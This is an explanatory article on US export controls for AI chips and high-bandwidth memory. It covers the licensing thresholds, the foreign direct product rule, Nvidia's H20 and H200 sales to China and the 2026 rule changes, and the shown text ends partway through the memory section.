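# US export controls on AI chips, memory and model weights, and their extension to cloud computing

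## How US export controls work and where the AI rules began

The United States restricts the sale abroad of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips, along with some related memory and know-how. A company that wants to ship such a chip to China, and now to many other countries, needs a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department. The restrictions date from October 7, 2022, and BIS has revised them repeatedly. In the most recent revision, on November 19, 2026, it began to require a license for chips bound for data centers that sell large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

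BIS works under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which requires the President to control the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items within US jurisdiction, "whether by United States persons or by foreign persons". BIS can therefore regulate a sale of such items between two foreign companies with no presence in the United States. The government may use export controls only after fully considering their effect on the US economy, and only as far as necessary to further foreign policy or to restrict items that would add significantly to another country's military potential. Congress also cautioned that controls are generally less effective when the United States applies them alone to goods that buyers can easily find elsewhere. BIS mostly handles "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Weapons as such fall under other statutes, which *The U.S. Export Control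 System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021) surveys.

The detailed rules are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which apply to three kinds of act. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as an actual shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States in any manner, so sending a file can count. BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* defines a reexport as a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country, such as when a firm in Malaysia sells its servers to another firm there. Renting out a chip by the hour while it stays in its rack does not obviously fit any of these, and BIS spent several years on that problem.

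### When an item needs a license

BIS can require a license only for items under its jurisdiction. Its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* lists the items "subject to the EAR", which include everything in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, and foreign-made goods with more than a set share of controlled American content. That share is 25 percent of the value for most goods, or 10 percent if the destination is under a strict embargo, as Iran is. Jurisdiction alone does not create a license requirement, and most ordinary goods subject to the EAR leave the country without any paperwork from BIS. A February 2022 clarification explained that the need for a license depends on the item's classification, destination, end user and end use (BIS, 2022).

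To classify an item, the exporter finds it on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). AI chips are in ECCN 3A090, where the 3 stands for electronics and the A for finished goods and components. Each entry lists the reasons for control, and the exporter checks whether those reasons apply to the destination country, so the same chip may need a license for China but not for France.

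Export controls also depend on the end user. BIS keeps an Entity List of organizations that it has reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, are involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or at significant risk of becoming involved in them. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decide who goes on it. They can add a name by majority vote but need unanimity to remove one, so the list tends to grow. A seller may need a license to ship even ordinary goods to a listed organization.

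End-use controls apply when the seller has "knowledge" that the item will serve a forbidden purpose. Under BIS's *Definitions of Terms*, knowledge includes awareness that a fact is highly probable as well as certainty. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the authorities assume that the whole firm has such knowledge if one employee does. BIS can also tell a company directly that a given shipment needs a license. Without such a notice, whether the controls apply depends largely on what the seller found out.

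The factories that make the best AI chips are largely in Taiwan, so BIS would miss most AI chips if it could regulate only American goods. It reaches foreign-made chips through the foreign direct product rule, which is a family of rules with a common structure. A foreign-made item comes under the EAR if it meets two conditions. First, it must be the direct product of specified US technology or software, or come from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Second, it must meet a further condition about destination, end user or end use. The first condition is easy to meet because advanced chipmaking uses American design software and machine tools nearly everywhere. The second therefore largely determines which chips are covered, and BIS has widened it several times.

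### One chip, from Taiwan to Malaysia

Suppose an American company designs an AI chip for data centers, a factory in Taiwan makes it, and the designer sells it to a Malaysian-owned data center operator. The chip never enters the United States.

The chip is still subject to the EAR because the factory used American tools and BIS now applies the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips to destinations worldwide. BIS kept that scope in its rule of November 19, 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia is therefore a reexport. If the chip is powerful enough for ECCN 3A090, the seller needs a license, because in November 2026 BIS added a license requirement for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that buyers there would divert chips. If the buyer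 were a subsidiary of a US company, the seller could rely on an exclusion and file a report instead.

The seller still has to check the Entity List and the buyer's plans. If the seller has knowledge that the operator will use the chips to sell computing power to Chinese companies on a large scale, a separate license requirement applies, whatever the country. The obligations continue after delivery. Reselling the chips within Malaysia is an in-country transfer, and shipping them to Shanghai is another reexport. Whoever holds the chips at the time must make a new check for each transfer or reexport, even if they had no part in the original sale.

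Earlier rules would have treated the same sale differently. Under the October 2022 rule, the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips would have covered it only if the seller had knowledge that the chip was going to China or into equipment going there. A year later BIS extended the rule to more countries and to any buyer with its headquarters or parent company in China, but a Malaysian-owned buyer in Malaysia could still buy the chip freely. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have brought the sale into a worldwide licensing system, but BIS never enforced it.

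### Licenses, exceptions and interim rules

A license is BIS's permission for a particular transaction or set of transactions. A license exception is a standing permission in the regulations, which a seller may use without applying if the transaction meets its conditions. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which set its first AI chip controls, made few exceptions available. Sellers could use them to repair equipment and update software they had already lawfully shipped, and to supply US government agencies, but for little else. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) lets a data center that passes a review in advance receive chips without a license for each shipment.

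How BIS reviews a license application can matter more than whether it requires a license. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless the applicant persuades them otherwise, while under case-by-case review they weigh each application on its facts. In October 2022 BIS set a presumption of denial for most applications under the new chip controls. It promised case-by-case review for chipmaking equipment going to plants in China whose owners were headquartered in the United States or a friendly country, and said it would consider the level of the technology, the customers and the plant's compliance plans. A change in review policy can open a market without any change to the list of controlled chips. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), for example, moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

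BIS has issued most of these measures as interim final rules, which take effect before the agency considers public comments. Parts of the 2022 rule took effect on October 7, six days before the text appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. The chip entry took effect on October 21, and comments were due by December 12. BIS used the same form for *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), for *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which concerns chip factories, and for the remote access rule announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Interim final rules give buyers less time to stockpile, but companies must comply with them before anyone outside government has had a chance to point out flaws in them.

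### Why training an AI model takes so many chips

Training a large AI model means repeatedly adjusting its weights, which are billions of numbers, to improve its output. Each adjustment takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic. A leading model of recent years might plausibly take 10²⁶ operations to train. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second would need more than 10,000 years to do that, and ten thousand such chips would need a little over a year if they always ran at full speed. In practice they run slower, partly because each chip has to fetch weights and data from memory before it can calculate, so a fast processor with slow memory spends much of its time idle. The chips must also constantly exchange partial results, so a slow link between them delays the whole run. A government that wants to limit training can therefore restrict the speed of the chips, their memory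 or the links between them, and BIS has tried all three at various times.

### The rule of October 7, 2022

BIS began with the chip and its links. The original ECCN 3A090 covered a chip only if it met two conditions together. The chip had to be capable of moving 600 gigabytes or more per second to and from other chips, counting both directions and leaving out ordinary working memory. And its processing score had to reach 4,800, where

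score = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation.

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. In BIS's two examples, a chip scores 4,800 by performing 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers (600 × 8) or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers (300 × 16). Chips can usually work about twice as fast on numbers half as long, so without multiplying by bit length, the score would depend on the manufacturer's choice of format. BIS told exporters to use the highest score the chip could reach, based on the best figures in the manufacturer's manual or brochure. They could not count the higher speeds that some chips reach by skipping zeros in the data.

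3A090 covered only chips that met both the processing and link-speed thresholds, so a chip with double the threshold processing score but links of 500 gigabytes per second was exempt. CSET reports that Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, built products for China to fit this gap, which was legal. BIS came to think that such chips were nearly as capable of training AI models as the controlled ones, and it dropped the link condition a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

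The 2022 rule also covered computers and circuit boards containing the controlled chips, under a companion entry, ECCN 4A090, so that nobody could avoid the control by shipping a full server. BIS also required licenses for a range of items when the seller knew they would go into a supercomputer in China. It defined a supercomputer as a system capable of at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations a second (or 200 quadrillion 32-bit ones) within 41,600 cubic feet. The rule widened the foreign direct product rule for 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List, and it restricted chipmaking equipment and the help that Americans could give to advanced chip production in China. BIS expected about 1,600 additional license applications a year for the new chip and computer entries, and five for the supercomputer and chipmaking end uses.

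The stated reasons were mostly military. According to BIS, China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, to run autonomous systems for jamming and signals intelligence, and to improve calculations for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. BIS also cited surveillance of citizens without regard for human rights. At a briefing later that month, BIS (2022) said more broadly that the United States should stop settling for a relative advantage in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips and instead "maintain as large of a lead as possible".

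BIS's evidence concerned particular institutions, such as the National University of Defense Technology, which had used US-origin processors in two supercomputers believed to serve nuclear weapons work. Yet 3A090 applied to every buyer in China, including hospitals and video game companies. BIS's argument for going beyond particular institutions relied on "military-civil fusion", the Chinese government's policy of removing barriers between civilian and military industry, which makes it harder for a seller to tell where a product will end up. BIS made this argument about Americans who support Chinese chipmaking, but it applies equally to chips, because a control that depends on the seller's knowledge will stop few dangerous sales if the seller cannot tell which customers are dangerous. This is a reasonable argument for a country-wide rule, but such a rule also cuts off civilian buyers, and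 the argument does not address the 2018 Act's caution about acting alone. BIS acknowledged that the new control was unilateral and said it would substitute a multilateral one if a relevant group of countries adopted it.

BIS made these main changes to the controls between October 2022 and November 2026:

| Published | Form | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| October 13, 2022 (released October 7) | Interim final rule | BIS requires licenses for AI chips, supercomputer items and chipmaking equipment going to China. |
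| October 25, 2023 (released October 17) | Interim final rule | BIS drops the link condition and covers more chips and more countries. |
| October 2, 2024 | Final rule | BIS opens advance approval to foreign data centers. |
| December 5, 2024 | Interim final rule | BIS adds high-bandwidth memory and new foreign direct product rules. |
| January 15, 2025 | Interim final rule | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule on worldwide chip licensing and model weights; in May 2025 it announces that it will not enforce it. |
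| January 16, 2025 | Interim final rule | BIS tightens the checks that chip factories and packaging firms make on their customers. |
| January 15, 2026 | Final rule | BIS moves some chips for China and Macau to case-by-case review. |
| November 19, 2026 | Interim final rule | BIS requires licenses for chips in data centers that sell large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, adds five countries and rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule. |

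## Which chips are controlled and which may be sold to China

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip bound for China needed a license only if it was fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip at the time, barely met both conditions. It performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, above the threshold of 4,800. Its links carry 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the threshold.

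Nvidia responded with the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. It also slowed the links of the A100's successor, the H100, from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold that version as the H800. Both new chips did the arithmetic that AI models mostly need as fast as the originals. Because of its slower links, the H800 could be sold to China without a license, even though it did about three times as much of that arithmetic per second as the A100, which needed one.

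Slower links do less harm to training than these figures suggest. A chip can send the results of one step while it calculates the next, so in a well-planned training run much of the communication adds no time. BIS came to the same view and dropped the link condition in October 2023.

### Total processing performance and performance density

That left BIS with the arithmetic score, which was too blunt to use alone. As CSET explains, officials may have worried that Chinese companies would simply buy more chips from below the 4,800 threshold, and they probably wanted to lower it to 1,600. But a threshold that low would also have covered discontinued data center chips and ordinary gaming cards. BIS therefore added a second measure, and it treated chips for data centers more strictly than others. It also renamed the arithmetic score total processing performance (TPP). The new measure is:

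performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimeters

TPP is still trillions of operations per second multiplied by bit length, but BIS has tightened the definition. One commenter complained that the industry did not use "operations" consistently, and BIS agreed that the old wording was ambiguous. Under the new definition, a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, which is also how manufacturers count them.

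A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. The applicable area includes every processor die with three-dimensional transistors, typically those of the 16-nanometer generation or later, but excludes separate memory stacks in the same package. Density roughly indicates how advanced a chip is, because better design and manufacturing fit more operations into each square millimeter and usually also save energy.

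For chips designed or marketed for data centers, CSET gives these bands:

| Entry | TPP | Performance density | Sale to China under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any | License, usually refused |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | License, usually refused |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |

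If a chip fits both an "a" band and a "b" band, the stricter "a" treatment applies. The A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and a die of 826 square millimeters, so its density is about 6.0 and it falls under both parts of 3A090.a. For slower chips, die area can decide the outcome. A data center chip with a TPP of 2,000 needs a full license if its die measures 300 square millimeters (density 6.7). At 500 square millimeters (4.0), the seller only has to give notice, and at 700 (2.9), the chip is outside 3A090.

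Manufacturers cannot get under the thresholds by splitting a processor into pieces. They must calculate both measures at the highest level of integration, up to a whole circuit board, so four processors with a TPP of 1,500 each make a board with a TPP of 6,000. BIS also refused a request to exempt computers that contain only one controlled chip.

### Gaming cards and the notification exception

Under these bands, a chip not designed or marketed for data centers never needs a regular license. If its TPP is 4,800 or more, the seller can use a license exception called Notified Advanced Computing. Below 4,800, the chip controls don't apply. The data center chips in 3A090.b qualify for the same exception. For China and the other arms-embargoed destinations, the seller must notify BIS at least 25 days before shipping, which gives the government time to object. CSET calls this an expedited license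 and observed in 2023 that nobody outside BIS knew what standard BIS would apply. For all other destinations, the seller needs neither a license nor a notice.

A data center chip can face stricter controls than a gaming card with the same TPP. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card with a TPP of about 5,285, needs only advance notice for export to China, while a data center chip with that TPP would need a full license. A gaming card with a TPP of 4,700 needs neither, although it has roughly twice the TPP of the fastest data center chip that Nvidia could sell to China freely.

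To decide whether a chip is for data centers, BIS and company lawyers look at its features, such as a socket for fast connections to other chips, and at how the designer advertises it in data sheets and press releases. These show what the designer intended, but a buyer can still fill a server room with cards sold for games or office workstations. Such cards usually lack fast links to each other, so they are poorly suited to large training runs, but many are good enough to run a finished model.

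### The H20 and the missing measure

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the 2023 rule. It performs 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368. Its die measures about 814 square millimeters, the same as the H100's, so its density is about 2.9. The TPP is just below the 2,400 at which 3A090.b.1 begins, and the density is below the 3.2 at which 3A090.b.2 begins. If the H20 had the same performance on a die smaller than 740 square millimeters, exporting it to China would have required at least advance notice to BIS. Switching off part of a large chip lowers its TPP but not its area, so its density falls too.

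This table compares the main chips, using Nvidia's published specifications for its fastest server versions. The last two columns show whether each chip meets the thresholds for a regular license to China.

| Chip | Link speed (GB/s) | TPP | Density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 2022 thresholds | 2023 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.0 | about 2,000 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 | about 2,000 | No | Yes |
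| H100 | 900 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3,350 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 400 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3,350 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | No | No |
| H200 | 900 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes |

The H20 has only 15 percent of the H100's TPP but faster memory. Neither TPP nor density measures memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data from its memory. Bandwidth can matter more than arithmetic speed for running a language model, because the model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read all the model's weights for each token.

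A model with 70 billion weights of one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes, and a chip serving a single user must read all of it to produce each token. The H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes a second, so it can produce at most 4,000 ÷ 70, or about 57, tokens a second. The H100 can produce at most 48. Arithmetic is hardly a constraint in this case, because each token takes about 140 billion operations and the H20 can do 296 trillion a second on 8-bit numbers, enough for more than 2,000 tokens a second.

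The H20 loses this advantage when many people use the model at once, because a chip can read the weights once and apply them to every user's next token. On the same simple figures, the H20 reaches the limit of its arithmetic speed at about 37 simultaneous users and the H100 at about 295. The H20 is therefore good for giving a few users quick answers but poor for training a large model from scratch. BIS wrote the 2023 rule mainly to limit training, so leaving memory out fit that aim. But some newer training methods have a model generate a great deal of text and learn from its more successful attempts, so they also benefit from fast memory.

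### Following a company to its headquarters

The 2023 rule also covered Chinese companies that bought chips through subsidiaries abroad. A subsidiary in Germany, for example, could take delivery of the chips while engineers in Beijing used them over the internet. BIS said it wanted to stop Chinese companies from "setting up cloud or data servers in other countries" to continue training their models.

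BIS applies a headquarters test to exports of 3A090.a chips. A seller needs a license to send one to any country if it has knowledge that a party to the transaction is headquartered in Macau or a country under US arms embargo (Country Group D:5, which includes China), or has an ultimate parent headquartered there. The party can be the purchaser, an intermediate or final recipient, or the end user. According to CSET, BIS had never before used an end user's headquarters in this way to prevent circumvention.

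The same rule extended the chip controls to 43 more countries, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, so licensing now depended on both where a buyer was located and where it was headquartered. According to CSET, BIS would probably refuse an application to export H100s to a Saudi subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, approve one for a Saudi subsidiary of the French cloud company OVHcloud, and decide case by case on one for a German subsidiary of Tencent, another Chinese company. Gaming cards such as the RTX 4090 could go to subsidiaries of Chinese companies in Saudi Arabia or Germany without a license.

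The headquarters test is easy to apply to Alibaba or Tencent, whose headquarters are well known. It is harder to apply to a newly registered company with hidden owners, because the license requirement depends on what the seller knows. BIS was still issuing guidance on subsidiaries in May 2026. The test also covers only the parties to a sale, so it did not apply to a Chinese company that rented H100s from an American or Malaysian provider. In 2023, BIS only asked for public comments on such rentals.

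### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025 the government closed the gap that had allowed H20 sales, without changing the formula. It used its power to tell a company directly that a product needs a license. Nvidia disclosed that the requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. Neither memory bandwidth nor link speed was part of the 2023 formula.

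Three months later the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume H20 shipments (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In August 2025 Nvidia and its American rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales to China. The license requirement stayed in place.

In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and faster memory. Its TPP is 6.7 times the H20's and more than three times the 3A090.a.1 threshold. In a social media post quoted by ArcaMax, Trump added that 25 percent would go to the United States.

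BIS put the decision into effect on January 15, 2026. It kept the 3A090 thresholds but changed how it reviews applications. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bandwidth limit covers all memory attached to the chip, inside or outside its package. BIS had no such limit in 2023, and this one applies only to its review policy.

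BIS named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of qualifying chips. The MI325X performs about 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 20,900, just under the limit. Nvidia's B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, is well above both limits, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a memory bandwidth of about 8,000 gigabytes per second.

### The conditions of January 2026

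To have an application reviewed case by case, a seller must certify that several conditions hold:

- The exports will not delay any order from customers in the United States, or take factory capacity away from chips for them.
- The total TPP of the product exported to China and Macau will be no more than 50 percent of the total shipped to US customers for use in the United States.
- The chips are not for military or weapons purposes, and no military end user or company on the Entity List will receive them or have remote access to them.
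- The recipient has described its know-your-customer (KYC) procedures and its physical security.
- An independent US laboratory will test every shipment in the United States before export.

The volume cap can allow large shipments, because sellers count all US shipments from the product's launch up to the date of the application. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers over two years, it could send 500,000 to China at once. The cap also applies to each product separately, so it does not limit China's overall share of American chips.

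The laboratory may test a sample from each batch. It checks that the chips are no more powerful than the application states, which prevents a seller from shipping a better chip under an approved name. But the laboratory cannot tell who will use the chips after delivery, which was the critics' main worry. If the recipient rents out computing power, the seller must list the intended remote users from China and seven other countries. The seller must also verify that the recipient will not pass on models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission. The seller, and therefore BIS, depends on the recipient for much of this information, and the recipient has an incentive to give reassuring answers. BIS says it will routinely check the certifications, using whatever methods it considers appropriate.

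The case-by-case policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for direct shipments from Taiwan to Shanghai, and for Chinese-headquartered buyers in other countries. Oddly, this means Alibaba has a fair chance of getting H200s for a data center in Shanghai, within reach of the Chinese authorities, but should expect a refusal for the same chips in Germany.

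### Paying for permission

The restriction to exports from the United States also lets the US government collect a tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States before it can send them to China under the new policy, and they incur a 25 percent tariff on entry. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes the tariff as the purpose of the detour.

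The tariff is easier to defend legally than the 15 percent share of H20 revenue. The Export Control Reform Act prohibits any fee in connection with the submission, processing or consideration of a license application, and a payment made to get a license looks very much like such a fee. Because Nvidia and AMD could not lawfully make the sales without a license, it is a weak defense to say that they agreed to pay and that the money was not a fee for handling an application. Nvidia also reported in August 2025 that the government had not published a regulation setting out the payment.

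The Constitution separately forbids taxes on goods exported from any state. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbor charge on exports because it was a percentage of the cargo's value, which did not fairly match the exporters' use of the harbors. A charge based on a percentage of revenue has the same defect. But it is doubtful whether the ban covers H20s shipped directly from Taiwan to China, since they never leave from a US state.

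The position is reversed for the H200. The Constitution allows tariffs on imports, but these chips do then leave from a US state, and a challenger could argue that a tariff on goods that enter the country only to go on to China is a disguised export tax. The companies with the clearest right to sue also wanted the licenses, so a court was unlikely to decide either point quickly.

### What the government licensed and what arrived

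On November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records that BIS normally keeps confidential. BIS had approved exports of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, dates the approvals to December 2025 through May 2026. BIS approved about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million chips that companies had asked to ship.

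Tencent received approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, the search company Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31 percent of the total. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called that share "astonishing" and doubted that the Commerce Department had done a serious security review. He spoke of chips "sent to China", but the records show only approvals. According to Inquisitr, the Pentagon added some of the buyers to its list after BIS had cleared their licenses. The list is separate from the Entity List, and being on it does not by itself disqualify a buyer under the January conditions.

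There is other evidence that the reviews were hasty. Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). The Commerce Department responded that the January rule imposes significant extra security requirements on applicants.

Far fewer chips reached Chinese data centers. In May 2026 Reuters reported that about ten Chinese companies had clearance to buy H200s but had received none. On July 14 Kessler told the committee that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had each received about 10,000 by mid-August.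 By early November several large internet companies had about that many.

A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take nearly ten months on 10,000 H200 chips and less than three weeks on the 150,000 that BIS approved for Tencent. These estimates assume that the run uses 40 percent, a plausible share, of the roughly 989 trillion 16-bit operations an H200 can perform each second.

By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which wanted to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that around 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Chinese officials had reportedly told companies in July that they could buy limited numbers for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000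 in total, and should prefer Chinese processors for running models. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Beijing also required companies to keep most of their US-licensed chips outside the mainland. Since BIS presumptively denies licenses for chips going to Chinese companies' data centers in other countries, Hong Kong was one of the few places where the companies could keep them.

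On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter to October 25, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That seems too little for the reported stockpile of 600,000 chips, since it comes to $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of the price of an H200. Either Nvidia booked most of the revenue from the stockpile in other quarters or had not yet booked it, or the stockpile is smaller than the two people said.

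Chinese companies were meanwhile buying weaker chips in large numbers. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, an export-compliant Nvidia product, with a combined list price above $35 billion. If each card did a tenth of an H200's arithmetic, three million of them would in theory match 300,000 H200s, though coordinating work across so many cards would be much harder. Officials had lowered the TPP threshold in 2023 out of concern about purchases like this, but a per-chip threshold cannot limit how many chips a customer buys.

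### The case for and against selling

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, argued for years that the United States should compete for the Chinese market, and called conceding it "a disservice to our country". His main argument, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*, was that restrictions could give Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, a protected market in which to grow. BIS had acknowledged in 2023 that its controls might give Chinese suppliers an opening, and said it aimed them at "key gateway items" that Chinese companies needed and could not get at home.

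Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the sales on narrower grounds, saying in November 2026 that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Under BIS's 2023 test, however, a chip's age matters less than whether China can make its equal. Reuters reports that Chinese alternatives have yet to match the H200's capabilities.

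The best-known opponent in Congress was Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. At a hearing in January 2026, Mast argued that China would likely overtake the United States in AI if it could buy Nvidia's chips freely. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) reports that expert witnesses at the hearing doubted China was about to take the lead, but they too warned that more American chips could speed up its AI and military programs. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, also opposed selling China powerful chips. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers and Nvidia profits from selling to them, so both companies had a commercial interest in the outcome.

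Mast had introduced a bill in December 2025 that would require the government to notify Congress before such sales (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval*, 2025). The committee approved it in January by 42 votes to 2 (Roll Call, 2026). David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, opposed it and endorsed a post saying the bill would handicap the President in dealing with China.

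The events of 2026 weaken Huang's argument. It assumes that Chinese companies will buy American chips instead of Huawei's if Washington lets them, but Beijing held back most of the H200s and told companies to prefer Chinese chips for running models, which protected Huawei's market whatever BIS decided. Demand for the American chips was still strong. By the end of October an eight-chip H200 server cost more than six million yuan in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier. That supports the critics' view that the chips would add something China lacked, although too few arrived to show how much difference a large supply would make.

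## Controls on high-bandwidth memory and on chip foundries

Beijing can tell companies to prefer Chinese processors only if China can make enough of them. Huawei's AI chips need two parts that are hard to manufacture: processor dies and the stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside them. For years Huawei got many of the dies from Taiwan and most of the memory from South Korea. BIS restricted exports of the memory in December 2024 and, six weeks later, tightened the rules for foundries, the factories that make dies to other companies' designs.

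### What high-bandwidth memory does

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is ordinary working memory in an unusual shape. The manufacturer stacks several thin memory dies, links them with thousands of vertical wires through the silicon, and mounts the stack next to the processor. Because the distance is so short, a stack can have 1,024 data lines, while a typical graphics memory chip has 32. In HBM3, the generation used in Nvidia's H100, each line can carry 6.4 billion bits a second, so one stack can deliver:

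1,024 × 6.4 billion ÷ 8 bits per byte = about 819 gigabytes per second

BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) notes that nearly all advanced chips for AI data centers contain HBM, and that Chinese-designed AI chips rely on imported HBM. Huawei's Ascend 910C, for example, combines two processor dies with eight stacks of HBM.

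SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all the world's HBM. HBM is difficult to make because it consists of stacked layers of memory, and one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer has a 99 percent chance of working, about 92 percent of eight-layer stacks work, but at 95 percent per layer only 66 percent do. A newcomer that makes acceptable ordinary memory can therefore still lose a third of its HBM stacks.

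### How BIS defined the controlled memory

The December 2024 rule added HBM to the chip entry as ECCN 3A090.c. (The same package restricted more chipmaking equipment and put 140 more organizations on the Entity List.) The new entry covers memory with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2, where:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area in square millimeters

BIS set the limit on each stack's bandwidth divided by its area, which prevents chip designers from avoiding the control by using more stacks that are smaller and slower. They could have done so at little extra cost if the limit had applied to bandwidth per stack. The entry also covers memory that does not follow the industry's HBM standards, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the control by inventing its own format.

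The table applies the formula to three generations of HBM and to graphics memory, using manufacturers' bandwidth figures and approximate areas.

| Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Area (mm²) | Density | Separate sale to a Chinese company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 graphics memory | 64 | 168 | 0.4 | Outside 3A090.c |
| HBM2 | 256 | 92 | 2.8 | License, or the exception described below |
| HBM2E | 460 | about 110 | about 4.2 | License |
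| HBM3 | 819 | about 110 | about 7.4 | License |

BIS said that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the threshold, and the table shows how far the threshold is from ordinary memory. A manufacturer would have to cut HBM3's bandwidth by nearly three quarters to get under it. Memory makers therefore have much less room to design a product just below the limit, as Nvidia did with the H20 under the processor thresholds.

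If a stack comes inside a package, the exporter divides its bandwidth by the area of the package rather than the area of the stack. On the figures above, an HBM3 stack in a package larger than about 410 square millimeters would fall below the threshold. This is a flaw in the drafting but not an obvious way around the control, because the buyer would have to remove the stack or accept a package too bulky to sit close to a processor.

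### How a US rule reaches Korean memory

SK Hynix would need a US license to sell a stack made in South Korea to a chip designer in Shanghai. Although the seller and the goods are Korean, the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips also covers items classified under 3A090.c. In another part of the December 2024 rule, BIS wrote that one can presume any integrated circuit was made with at least one American tool.

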